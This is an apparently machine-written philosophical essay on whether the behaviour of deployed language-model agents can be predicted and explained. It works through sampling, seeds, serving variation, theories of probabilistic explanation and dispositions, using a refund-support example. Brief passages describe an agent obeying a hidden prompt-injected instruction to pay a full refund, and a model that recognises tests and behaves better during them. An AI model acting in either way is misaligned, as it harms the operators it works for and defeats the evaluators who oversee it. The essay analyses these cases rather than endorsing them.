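# Can the behaviour of deployed AI systems be predicted and explained from its causes? Determinism, random sampling and dispositions

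## How a deployed language model produces its output, and the terms of the question

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of words and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next, and separate software then picks one. Companies turn such models into chatbots and automated assistants by adding instructions, memory and tools, and they run the result on servers that many customers share. These products can give different replies to the same request, whether two people send it or one person sends it twice. The difference may be only a few words of text, but if the product can issue refunds, one customer may get a refund that another does not.

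This variability makes it harder to predict what a system will do and to explain afterwards why it did it. Explanations of AI behaviour often cite a tendency. If an assistant praises a bad business plan, for example, the explanation might be that the model tends to flatter. But the same model, given the same plan, might have criticised it. Does the tendency then explain the praise, or must a proper explanation cite causes that guaranteed it? The answer depends partly on philosophy and partly on how the system works.

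Here, a *deployed system* means the model together with its instructions, the software that picks the words, the servers, the memory, the tools and the users. The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, are only one part of the system.

### From a request to a token

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the length of an English token as roughly four characters and shows "ChatGPT is great!" divided into six tokens.

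*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows how a model produces a single token, using the running example of a customer-support agent answering a customer who has written in about a refund. To keep the arithmetic simple, the paper gives the model a context (the text it receives as input) of just three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please", and only four tokens to choose from. Each of the four stands for an action: look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask the customer to clarify, or deny the request. A real model has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to choose from, and the name of an action usually takes several.

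The model first reduces the context to a list of numbers, the hidden vector, which in the example has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5. Each candidate token has its own list, learned in training. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant specific to that token. The token "lookup" has the list 2.0 and 1.0 and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. "Escalate" scores 1.35, "clarify" 1.0 and "deny" −1.0. Engineers call these raw scores *logits*. No step so far is random, so the same context, weights and arithmetic give the same scores.

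Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. At T = 1, the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They sum to about 19.125, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.637 for lookup, 0.202 for escalate, 0.142 for clarify and 0.019 for deny.

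The sampler then picks a token at random, in proportion to the four probabilities. These can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, lookup covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalate runs from there to 0.839, clarify runs to 0.981, and deny takes the rest. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.70, it falls in escalate's stretch, and the customer goes to a human. At temperature 0.5, lookup's stretch extends to 0.869, so the same number selects lookup.

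| Temperature | Lookup | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Action if the draw is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | Lookup |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | Escalate |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | Escalate (just: its stretch ends at 0.708) |

The probabilities and the random draw together determine the action, but neither does so alone. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025), a note on using language models to simulate a coin toss, defines sampling as a deterministic function of a distribution and a number between 0 and 1.

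*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that providers run the models they advertise, reports that most engines add separate random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The line from 0 to 1 is an easier way to picture the draw, and each token has the same probability under either method. However, the two methods can give different answers about what a given run would have produced had the scores been different.

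Operators often trim the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the support agent keeps its top two tokens, the probability of lookup rises to about 0.76 and that of escalate to 0.24, so a draw of 0.70 now gives lookup even at temperature 1. Denial, which had a chance of about one in fifty, becomes impossible, so a setting outside the weights can rule out a rare behaviour. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software normally skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token, though this still does not make a shared service perfectly repeatable.

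After picking a token, the software appends it to the context and the model scores all the candidates again. A reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred rounds. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different token early on can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens.

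### Seeds, and why a sampled run can repeat itself exactly

Computers normally get their draws from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that follows a fixed rule to produce numbers with no obvious pattern. A toy version multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, which are divided by 16 to get draws of 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. If the support agent uses these draws at temperature 1 on four identical requests, it looks up the order for the first three and escalates the fourth. Starting from 7 again produces the same four actions. The starting value is called the *seed*. The toy generator repeats itself after sixteen steps and real ones after vastly more, but in both the seed determines the whole sequence.

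Hydari and Iqbal use this to argue that a sampled run is reproducible in principle. If two copies of a model have the same weights, context and sampling code, they compute the same scores and therefore the same probabilities. If their generators are also in the same state, they draw the same token. Each copy appends that token and its generator advances one step, so the two copies still match when they produce the next token, and so on to the end of the reply.

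Its one premise that can fail in practice is that equal contexts always give equal scores. The premise holds with enough control over the hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for making model outputs checkable, reports a test of 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with the same type of graphics chip and the same software. Across 10,000 runs, the digital fingerprints of the prompts, scores and tokens all matched. Between two different types of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) relies on a corollary of the premise, which is that a model restarted partway through its own reply produces the same remainder if all other conditions are the same. For a sampled reply, those conditions include the random number generator's position as well as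 its seed, because a generator that starts over will produce the wrong draws.

OpenAI lets developers set a seed on some requests but describes the result as only "(mostly) deterministic". It also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters its serving setup, and warns of a small chance that replies will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, in its documentation of the same feature, calls some variability under matching conditions "not uncommon". Karvonen and colleagues found that, with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between a provider and someone re-running the model to check its output. The checker recomputes each token from the provider's preceding text, so an early mismatch does not affect later tokens. If exactly 98% of tokens matched and the mismatches were independent, only about 13% of 100-token replies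 would be identical throughout.

A device that takes its numbers from radioactive decay has no seed, and on the usual reading of quantum mechanics no earlier fact settles what the next number will be, so nobody could work out the 0.70 beforehand, even with complete knowledge of the machine. With a pseudo-random generator somebody could, in principle, unless the seed itself came from a physical source, as it does in some systems. With either source, an engineer could still record the 0.70 after the event and feed it back in to reproduce the escalation.

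### From tokens to actions

An *agent* is a system that uses a model's output to act, then acts again based on the result. Hydari and Iqbal describe its state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world. The agent assembles a context from that state, and the model generates an output from it. Ordinary software parses the output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state and repeats the process.

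In the refund dispute, the output might be a short piece of structured text that names the lookup tool and order number A173. The software runs the query, the database returns the order record, and the record is added to the context for the next round. If a few tokens had been different, the text would have named the escalation tool, and the model would have continued from a note that a human had taken over. In a chatbot, a difference of a few tokens might have changed only the phrasing.

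Variation also accumulates over steps. Suppose an agent takes five steps in a row, and at each one the most likely action has a probability of 0.637. The most likely sequence of actions then has a probability of only about 0.105, so an observer who predicts most steps correctly will still get most whole runs wrong.

The loop also makes explanation harder, because a harmful action may come after the step that determined it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that the fault lies in the decision one step earlier, which the call to the refund tool only carried out. He represents a run as a chain of states, actions and observations that ends with a score for the outcome. He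 treats the model call as the only input that must be recorded, because it may not give the same output again. He found that it did repeat exactly on a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### Where variation enters

The draw gets most of the attention, but it is one source of variation among several. The table adapts a typology from Hydari and Iqbal and fills it in for the support agent. (They have a further row for business consequences, which is where variation ends up.)

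| Layer | What can differ between two runs | In the support agent | What would hold it still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The draw | 0.70 gives escalate, 0.60 gives lookup | The same seed and generator position |
| Serving | Small numerical differences in the scores, or a changed model | The server groups the request with other customers' requests, and the scores shift slightly | Control over hardware, software versions and grouping |
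| Context | The text that reaches the model | A search of the refund policy returns a different paragraph | A saved copy of the full input |
| Parsing | How software reads the output as an action | A timeout sends the run down a fallback path | The same parser, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | What comes back after an action | The parcel is in transit during one run and delivered by the next | Recorded or simulated tool results |

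The serving layer is the least visible from outside. A server processes requests in groups, called *batches*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up its numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. This usually has no effect, but it can change the action if the draw lands almost exactly on the boundary between lookup and escalate. Providers also make changes without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and swapped low-level routines among the reasons commercial services vary. The methods it compares were run on the same day, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

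Fixing the random seed controls only the variation that comes from sampling. The environment can still change between runs, for example when a parcel arrives. This makes it hard for a developer to explain a failed run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the failure may come from a genuine defect, an unlucky sample, something in the environment, or some interaction of these, and current testing tools give limited help in telling them apart.

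### The terms of the question

*Determinism* means that a system's complete prior state allows only one outcome. Suppose the support agent runs at temperature 1 and we count the random number generator as part of it. If the generator is about to produce 0.70, then given the scores above, the agent can only escalate. If we leave the generator out, the same agent can do any of four things. Whether the agent is deterministic therefore depends on what we count as part of it. For a deployed system, that list is long and includes the order database and the requests other customers are sending to the same server.

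*Predictability* depends on whether a particular observer, with the information and computing power they have, can say in advance what will happen or how often. An engineer who holds the weights, the context and the seed can predict the escalation by running the agent privately beforehand, but the customer cannot. Simmons makes the same point about a coin, whose landing follows from physics once it leaves the hand. People call it random because they toss coins in ways that keep them from telling whether a throw will produce heads or tails.

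Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that text from future Claude models would carry a watermark that readers cannot notice. According to Raschka's account of the technique, a secret key and the last few tokens together set the seed that steers the choice of the next token. The choices look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can detect a pattern in them.

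Outsiders have also lost some controls. Anthropic returns an error if a developer requests a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and such requests can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). By default, Haiku 5.5 also does not return the text of any reasoning it generates before a reply, so a user does not see all the tokens on which the visible answer depends.

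Even an observer who knows nothing about the draw may be able to predict a *rate*, the share of outputs across a stated set of situations that show a behaviour. Someone who knows only the four probabilities does best by guessing "lookup" every time, and will be wrong in more than a third of cases. But she can predict that about 202 of 1,000 identical requests will end in escalation. If the draws are independent, the actual count will fall between roughly 177 and 227 about 95 times in 100. Real customers do not send identical requests, so a forecast for a live service also needs to estimate the mix of requests accurately.

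A *sufficient cause* is a set of prior conditions that together guarantee an outcome. For the escalation, the set contains the weights, the context, the temperature, the sampling code, the numerical conditions on the server and the draw of 0.70. Without the draw, the other conditions give escalation a probability of only 0.202, so they are not a sufficient cause.

Statisticians use *causal sufficiency* to mean the assumption that no unrecorded common cause affects the variables they are comparing. Despite the similar wording, this is unrelated to whether a cause is sufficient to guarantee its effect. Suppose an analyst finds in the support agent's logs that longer customer messages go with more escalations, and concludes that length causes escalation. Disputes over large sums may lead customers to write more and also, through the order record in the context, make escalation more probable.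 If so, and the logs leave out the sum, the assumption is false and the conclusion may be too.

A *disposition* is a property that consists in how a system would behave, or how likely it would be to behave that way, under stated conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile although nobody has dropped it. Similarly, the support agent at temperature 1 is disposed, with a probability of 0.637, to begin with a lookup when a customer disputes a refund. It has this disposition even while no customer is writing. The customer's message is the *triggering condition*. The *causal basis* is the internal structure that gives the agent the disposition, here the learned list of numbers for lookup, which lines up well with the hidden vector that such a message produces. Philosophers disagree about what more there is to a disposition. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869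 without changing the weights. The disposition that matters to the customer is that of the system as deployed, so a measurement at another setting may get its strength wrong.

These terms divide the opening puzzle into two questions. The first is whether anyone can predict and explain a deployed system's behaviour from what came before it and, if so, who can, and whether they can do so for single outputs or only for rates. The second is whether an explanation by disposition needs a sufficient cause behind it. Suppose the agent has a standing tendency to escalate about a fifth of disputed refunds, a customer disputes a refund, and the agent escalates. The tendency and the message were both in place beforehand, but given both, a lookup was about three times as likely as escalation.

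## Philosophical arguments: explaining an outcome its causes did not guarantee

Suppose two customers send the support agent identical messages about a refund. The agent looks up the first customer's order but denies the second customer's claim outright. At temperature 1, the lookup has a probability of 0.637 and the denial 0.019. The weights, text and settings are the same in both runs, so if they explain the lookup, it is hard to see why they would not also explain the denial. Philosophers of science have argued about cases like this since at least the 1950s, mostly using diseases and radioactive atoms as examples.

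### High and low probabilities

Carl Hempel (1968) treated an explanation as an argument whose premises state laws and particular circumstances and whose conclusion is the event. If the laws have no exceptions, the event follows with certainty. If a law is statistical, the premises can only make the event probable, and Hempel required that probability to be high. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this requirement with mononucleosis. About 99% of cases involve swollen lymph glands, so on Hempel's account the infection explains one patient's swelling but cannot explain why another infected patient has none.

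By this standard, nobody can explain the denial or the lookup, since even the lookup happens less than two-thirds of the time, which is far from certain. Longer outputs are even harder to explain, because almost any particular reply of several hundred words is extremely improbable, however sensible it is. Only coarse features that nearly every sample shares, such as the reply being in English, would meet Hempel's standard. Railton makes a similar objection using a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped at any particular red stop, even though it has to stop at one of them to land on red.

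A case can fall under several statistical laws at once, so Hempel also required an explanation to use the narrowest class that, given what we currently believe, changes the probability. Suppose the patient with mononucleosis has had it before without swelling, and such people have a 0.9 probability of having no swelling the next time. Once we learn this, we can no longer explain his swelling by his infection. The customer cannot place the denial in a narrower class than the one that gives it a probability of 0.019. An engineer who knows the seed and the generator's position can, and given what she knows, the denial was certain. Hempel accepted that statistical explanations depend on what we know, but Railton thought an explanation should be true or false regardless of what anyone knows.

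Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon, both quoted in *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011), dropped the requirement that an explanation make its outcome highly probable. In Salmon's example, two brown-eyed parents each carry one gene variant for brown eyes and one for blue. On the textbook model, their child has a 0.75 probability of brown eyes and 0.25 of blue. Salmon, following Jeffrey, held that we understand a blue-eyed child just as well as a brown-eyed one. For Jeffrey, the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process was random and followed a certain law. According to Gijsbers, Hempel himself had dropped the requirement by 1977.

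For the support agent, this means that the softmax calculation explains the denial and the lookup equally well. If the agent denies a claim, an engineer who has worked through the scores and seen how a random number selects a token has missed nothing about the process. But suppose the agent denied 50 out of 100 identical requests, when we would expect about two from the formula. "By chance" would be a bad explanation, and a competent developer would look for a bug. Gijsbers reports a related objection from physics by Michael Strevens. Statistical mechanics gives a very high probability to heat flowing from hot objects to cold ones. Strevens asked why physicists counted that high probability as a success if the theory would have explained the reverse flow equally well.

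The best reply is to separate evidence from explanation, as Railton does. Fifty denials, unlike one, are strong evidence that the true probability is not 0.019, so an explanation that relies on that figure is probably false. If 0.019 is correct, its small size does not make the explanation any worse.

It is also hard to say which causes belong in the explanation. Nancy Cartwright, in an example Gijsbers also discusses, describes a plant that survives being sprayed with defoliant. The spraying made survival less likely, so it seems wrong to say that the plant survived because of it. Similarly, suppose a developer tells the support agent to look up every order before deciding, and this lowers the probability of a denial from 0.05 to 0.019. If the agent still denies a claim, the instruction helps to explain why the probability was 0.019, but the agent denied the claim despite the instruction.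 Jeffrey and Salmon may be right that the same process underlies both outcomes, but that does not mean every part of the process counts in favour of both.

### Deriving the chance, or giving the history

Railton described how to explain an improbable event, using the example of a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a very short interval. Such a nucleus lasts about 6.5 billion years on average, so decay in that interval is extremely unlikely. His explanation has four steps.

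1. Derive a law from quantum theory: every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−λθ) of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length θ, unless outside radiation disturbs it. Here λ is the decay constant for uranium-238.
2. State that this nucleus was uranium-238 and that no radiation disturbed it.
3. Deduce that it had that probability of decaying.
4. Add that it did decay.

The derivation in the first step matters most. In classical physics, a particle with an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts could not cross the barrier of about 24 million electronvolts around the nucleus. Quantum theory gives it a small chance of getting through. The decay did not have to happen, so the explanation shows only how it was possible and how probable it was.

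Railton limits his model to processes that are truly indeterministic: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". The support agent seems to fit the model's pattern well, since we derive the 0.019 probability of denial from the scores and the softmax formula, and then add that the agent denied the claim. But Railton's law must hold for every member of the class. If uranium nuclei came in two hidden types with different probabilities of decay, a law that gave them all the same probability would be false. Runs of a seeded sampler do come in two hidden types, because all the runs about to draw a number above 0.981 will end in denial and none of the others will.

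The toy generator from the previous section has only sixteen possible draws, the largest of which is 0.9375. An agent that used it would never deny a claim in this context, even though the softmax formula gives denial a probability of 0.019. A real generator matches the formula much more closely, but 0.019 is still a number that the software computes. It is a physical chance only if something like radioactive decay supplies the draws. Railton accepts the same consequence for gambling devices and weather forecasts, but he thinks we can go on describing them with probabilities for practical purposes.

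On David Lewis's less demanding account, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This does not require a law or a high probability, and an explanation can be more or less complete. A customer who learns that the agent read an outdated refund policy has part of the history, and an engineer with the full log has more of it. This is close to what people do when they investigate software. Lewis's account also lets us explain chance events, since an event can have a causal history without having been inevitable.

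### Paresis, and "why this rather than that?"

In 1959 Michael Scriven gave the example of Jones, a man who develops paresis, a brain disease caused by syphilis. Gijsbers examines this example at length. Jones's untreated syphilis seems a perfectly good explanation of his paresis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Salmon thought the explanation gave some understanding through a statistical law.

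Gijsbers reads it differently, on the assumption that paresis has a deterministic origin. There is then some further property, H, such that anyone with both untreated syphilis and H develops paresis, and Jones had H. We do not need to know what H is. With F for untreated syphilis, G for paresis and a for Jones, the argument runs:

F(a)
There is an H such that F(a) and H(a) together guarantee G(a), and H(a) is true.
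Therefore G(a).

On this reading, the apparently chancy cause is part of a sufficient cause that we have described incompletely. The explanation also no longer includes the probability. If H were smoking, the number of other syphilis patients who smoke would not help explain why Jones fell ill.

Gijsbers adds that low probabilities do matter when there is more than one possible cause. If smoking alone led to paresis in 40% of cases and syphilis led to it in 1%, and Jones smoked and had syphilis, we could not be confident in blaming the syphilis. Similarly, if the support agent can deny a claim only through an unlucky draw, the draw's rarity is no reason to doubt that explanation. But if the software also denies claims after a timeout, someone has to check which happened. Gijsbers also admits that anyone can explain any determined event by saying that something determined it, and that this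 gives no understanding. The explanation of Jones's paresis is better because it names the syphilis.

Many why-questions, as Lipton points out, have the form "Why this rather than that?", and the answer depends on the comparison. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, has paresis, but not why Jones rather than another man with untreated syphilis has it. Likewise, the refund policy and the customer's message do not seem to explain why the agent denied the claim rather than looking up the order, because the agent had the same policy and message when it looked up the other customer's order.

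Lewis and Railton held that we can explain an event produced by a truly random process, but never why it happened rather than the alternative. Gijsbers thinks every explanation involves a contrast, so he concludes that we cannot explain such an event at all. In his view, to say that it happened "by chance" is to admit this. He does allow that we can explain probabilities. Neptunium-229 has a half-life of four minutes, so we can explain why an atom of it had a 75% chance of decaying within eight minutes, but not why it did decay.

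Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls the position that Lewis and Railton share an untenable compromise. If we can explain an outcome that was not determined, he argues, we can also explain why it occurred rather than another. We do this by taking for granted that one of the two outcomes occurred and giving information relevant to which one it was, normally something that changes the probability of one relative to the other.

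Suppose someone raises the support agent's temperature from 1 to 2 and the agent then denies a claim. Given that the agent would either deny the claim or look up the order, the higher temperature raised the probability of a denial from about 3% to about 15%. On Hitchcock's account, the temperature helps explain why the agent denied the claim rather than looking up the order, even though a lookup was still far more likely.

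Gijsbers would not accept this. He considers one of Hitchcock's own examples, in which a photon passes through a polarising filter that an observer wrongly believed would block it. Telling the observer the filter's true angle removes her surprise. Gijsbers says it does so by explaining why the photon could pass, but it does not explain why the photon passed rather than being absorbed. Elzein, writing about free will, calls it a significant controversy whether contrastive explanation requires determinism.

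Much of this seems to be a disagreement about what counts as an answer. Both sides agree that the score of −1.0 and the temperature explain why the denial had a probability of 0.019. They also agree that the denial was possible because nobody had set the sampler to discard unlikely tokens. A developer can act on both facts.

### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

The idea that a complete cause guarantees its effect is very old. In *Causal Relations* (1967), Donald Davidson quotes John Stuart Mill's version, that the cause is the sum of all the conditions, positive and negative, upon which the effect invariably follows. Elizabeth Anscombe, in her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Causality and determination* (1971), attacked the assumption behind it that if an effect occurs in one case and not in another that looks the same, there must be some relevant difference between the two.

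Anscombe begins with infection. If I have been in contact with only one person who has a certain disease, and I then catch it, we conclude that I caught it from him. Yet a doctor asked after the contact whether I would fall ill could only have said "maybe". A defender of Mill will reply that the doctor does not know all the conditions. Anscombe answers that this assumes there is a full set of conditions to know. Even if there is, we can understand the claim that I caught the disease from him without settling the matter. So guaranteeing an effect cannot be part of what "cause" means. She says that effects derive from their causes, as a child derives from its parents, and that this is what all causes have in common.

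Anscombe turns to a ball that bounces off many others before it lands in one of a row of pipes, so that her argument doesn't rely on ignorance alone. Each impact has a cause, which a slow-motion film would show. But tiny errors in measuring the ball's starting position grow with every collision, so nobody could have calculated where it would land. Someone who believes in Newton's mechanics may still believe that only one path was possible, but no calculation could show this, so the belief rests on accepting the theory as exactly true. Physicists no longer accept Newton's theory at small enough scales.

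Anscombe's clearest case comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. It will explode if the counter reaches a certain reading, and nothing settles in advance whether that will happen. If the bomb does explode, nobody will doubt what caused the explosion. Anscombe accepts that some causes guarantee their effects if nothing interferes. Her example is rabies, which she says always kills without treatment. But she claims that this is an extra fact about rabies and that causes in general need not be like it. One weakness of her account is that "derives from" means little more than "is caused by", so she has not given a definition of causation that someone could apply to a disputed case.

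Jaegwon Kim, revising a theory by J. L. Mackie, gives a precise form to the opposing view. A set of properties is *minimally sufficient* for an effect if it guarantees the effect and no smaller part of it does. A short circuit that starts a fire belongs to such a set, along with conditions we leave out, such as the presence of oxygen. Davidson's comment on Mill suggests another way to defend sufficient causes, since a description can leave out conditions that the cause itself includes. In Mill's example, a man dies after slipping on a ladder, and his weight is one of the conditions left unmentioned. Davidson observes that if the man weighed twelve stone, his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man whether or not anyone says so.

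### Testing the two views on a sampler

Suppose the support agent uses a pseudo-random generator and the draw behind the denial was 0.99. The missing condition is then the generator's position, which differed between the two runs even though their weights, text and settings matched. The assumption that Anscombe rejected is true here, and an engineer has better grounds for believing it than anyone has in the case of the ball, because she can replay the run. On Kim's definition, a draw above 0.981 is one member of a minimally sufficient set.

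This supports Mill and Kim less than it might seem to. Suppose a developer finds that the agent had retrieved an old company policy against refunds, and that it never denies such claims once she removes the policy. She can conclude that the policy led to the denial without looking up the draw or even knowing whether the server uses a seed. In the same way, we can identify the source of the infection in Anscombe's example without knowing whether anything guaranteed the illness.

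Once the developer looks up the draw, she can answer the contrastive question. The agent denied the claim rather than looking up the order because the draw was 0.99 rather than, say, 0.60. That answer is true, but she learns almost nothing from it, because the number has no connection with refunds and the next request will get a new draw. At temperature 0.5, the same draw would have led the agent to ask the customer for clarification. The finding about the old policy would help her with future customers, even though the policy does not guarantee a denial.

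If we replace the generator with a device that gets its numbers from radioactive decay, the agent becomes very like Feynman's bomb. The denial still has to follow from a draw of 0.99, but nothing guarantees that draw. Railton's model now applies, which it did not before, and Gijsbers would say that we cannot explain the draw. Yet the developer's explanation does not change. The old policy led to the denial in the same sense as before, and removing it is still the remedy.

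With the radioactive device, the developer's explanation is just as good even though no complete version of it exists. This seems to me a strong reason to side with Anscombe on explanations of this kind, and against the view that the explanation is a sketch, acceptable because a complete version citing sufficient causes exists. Sufficient causes are still needed for other purposes, such as reproducing a particular output exactly.

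### Determined at one level, open at another

A seeded agent can only do one thing next, yet people describe it as having options and making choices. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that both descriptions can be correct because what is possible depends on the level of description. A physical description includes the exact state of every circuit, while a description at the level of agency includes only the system's beliefs, goals and options. Many physical states can correspond to the same state at the level of agency, and they may lead to different actions.

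Suppose a description of the support agent at the level of agency covers the customer's message, the policy and the agent's goals, but not the toy generator's position. That description fits all sixteen positions. In eleven of them the agent looks up the order next, in three it escalates, and in two it asks for clarification. The description therefore allows three different actions, even though the generator's position determines which one the agent takes.

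List holds that a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on goals and beliefs, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and its goals and beliefs control what it does. A system meets them if we best explain its behaviour by treating it as such an agent. He concludes that some AI systems may have free will in this practical sense, though he thinks moral responsibility would require more. He does not think these systems would have to be conscious or unpredictable. For example, List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

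The main objection is that alternatives of this kind are not real. Anscombe, writing decades before List, dismissed attempts to reconcile freedom with physical determinism. She argued that my freedom is an illusion if processes outside my control settle my physical movements in advance. In the support agent's case, the objection is that three actions seem possible only because the description omits the generator's position. List would reply that explanations of human behaviour also omit the state of individual neurons, and that this omission often improves them.

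Leaving out detail cannot be enough by itself, though, or a lottery machine would have free will. List sees no need to treat a chess computer as choosing its moves, because we can explain its play just as well by a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. If a system is too complex for a mechanical explanation like this to be feasible, he thinks the case for its free will is as good as it is for humans. One worry is that feasibility depends on the people doing the explaining. Better tools for studying a model's internal workings could make a mechanical explanation feasible without changing the model. List can answer that a good explanation in terms of agency is only evidence of free will, but the new tools would still have weakened that evidence.

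Random sampling gives the support agent alternatives, but it also makes List's condition about control harder to meet. List holds that a mental state controls an action only if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. If the agent's internal state just before the draw counts as its intention, that intention does not control either action in List's sense, because the same state sometimes leads to a lookup and sometimes to a denial.

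A defender of List could place the intention later. Once the agent has written "I will deny this claim" into its own context, it may deny the claim almost every time, whatever the later random draws are. The written sentence could then meet both of his requirements for control, even though a random draw helped to produce it. Experiments could test whether agents follow through on such sentences.

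## Philosophical arguments: explaining behaviour by a disposition

People who explain what a chatbot did rarely mention random draws or seeds. They usually cite a disposition, saying that the model tends to flatter or that the agent is prone to turning down old claims. Whether such an explanation requires sufficient causes depends on what it means to have a disposition, which philosophers have found hard to define.

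### When a fragile glass would not break

The obvious answer is that a glass is fragile if it would break when someone dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, a survey of the debate, gives the general form, known as the simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

C stands for the triggering conditions and M for the behaviour, which philosophers call the manifestation. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted this analysis, which replaces a hidden property with a claim about what would happen. Most philosophers now reject it, because outside interference can make the conditional true of an object that lacks the disposition or false of one that has it.

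C. B. Martin gave the example of a live electrical wire, which is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact. The wire is live now, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such a disposition *finkish* because the conditions that should reveal it remove it instead. Mark Johnston described a different problem, which he called *masking*. A glass cup wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it would not shatter if someone dropped it. He also described *mimicking*, in which an angel hates a sturdy gold chalice and will shatter it if anyone drops it. The conditional "it would shatter if dropped" is then true of the chalice, although the chalice is not fragile.

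All three can happen in a deployed system. Suppose the model behind the support agent tends to insult rude customers. A filter that deletes insults from its replies masks the tendency. A router that sends rude customers' messages to a more polite model works like Martin's device, because it replaces the original model just when the tendency would show. And if a customer asks for an insult as a joke, the model's insulting reply mimics a rude disposition that the model may not have.

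A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is better described as having a disposition with narrow triggering conditions. It insults rude customers when nothing in the text suggests a test. This resembles a finkish disposition, but the model's weights do not change during the test. The difference matters to a tester because she can get round the router by examining the original model directly, but direct access to a model that recognises tests will not help unless she also makes her messages look real.

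David Lewis tried to repair the conditional analysis by adding an intrinsic property, one the object has regardless of its surroundings. On his version, an object is disposed to M when C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and the object kept B, C and B would together cause it to M. This handles the wire, whose free electrons would conduct if the device left them alone, and the chalice, because the angel would cause it to break, rather than any intrinsic property of the chalice. It does not handle the cup, which keeps its structure and still does not break. Adding "under normal conditions" doesn't help much, because it is normal to pack fragile things. If "normal" just means that nothing prevents the breakage, the analysis reduces to the trivial claim that the cup would break unless something prevented it from breaking.

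### Tendencies that come in degrees

Michael Fara proposed replacing the conditional with sentences like "John walks to school", which stay true even if John takes the bus when it snows. In his analysis, an object is disposed to M when C if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. The words "in virtue of" exclude coincidences. The packed cup is still disposed to break when dropped, because "glass cups break when people drop them" is true despite exceptions like this one.

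Fara does not say how many exceptions are too many. In reply, van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, build on Quine's idea that a lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble because it is the same kind of thing as other lumps that dissolved. They analyse "sugar dissolves in water" as a claim about sugar's causal power to dissolve, which they state using the probabilistic causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Probabilities also help express that one liquid is more flammable than another when both are flammable, which is hard to express with a plain "would" statement.

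Language models suit this approach unusually well. Unlike any two mushrooms, two copies of a model can have identical weights, so what a tester learns from her copy applies to the customer's copy as long as the settings and inputs match. The simple analysis, by contrast, fails for the support agent even without filters or routers. At temperature 1, the agent looks up a disputed order with a probability of 0.637. Since it might well do something else, it is false that it *would* look up the order. The simple analysis therefore implies that it has no disposition to look up orders, whereas on a probabilistic analysis it has a disposition of strength 0.637.

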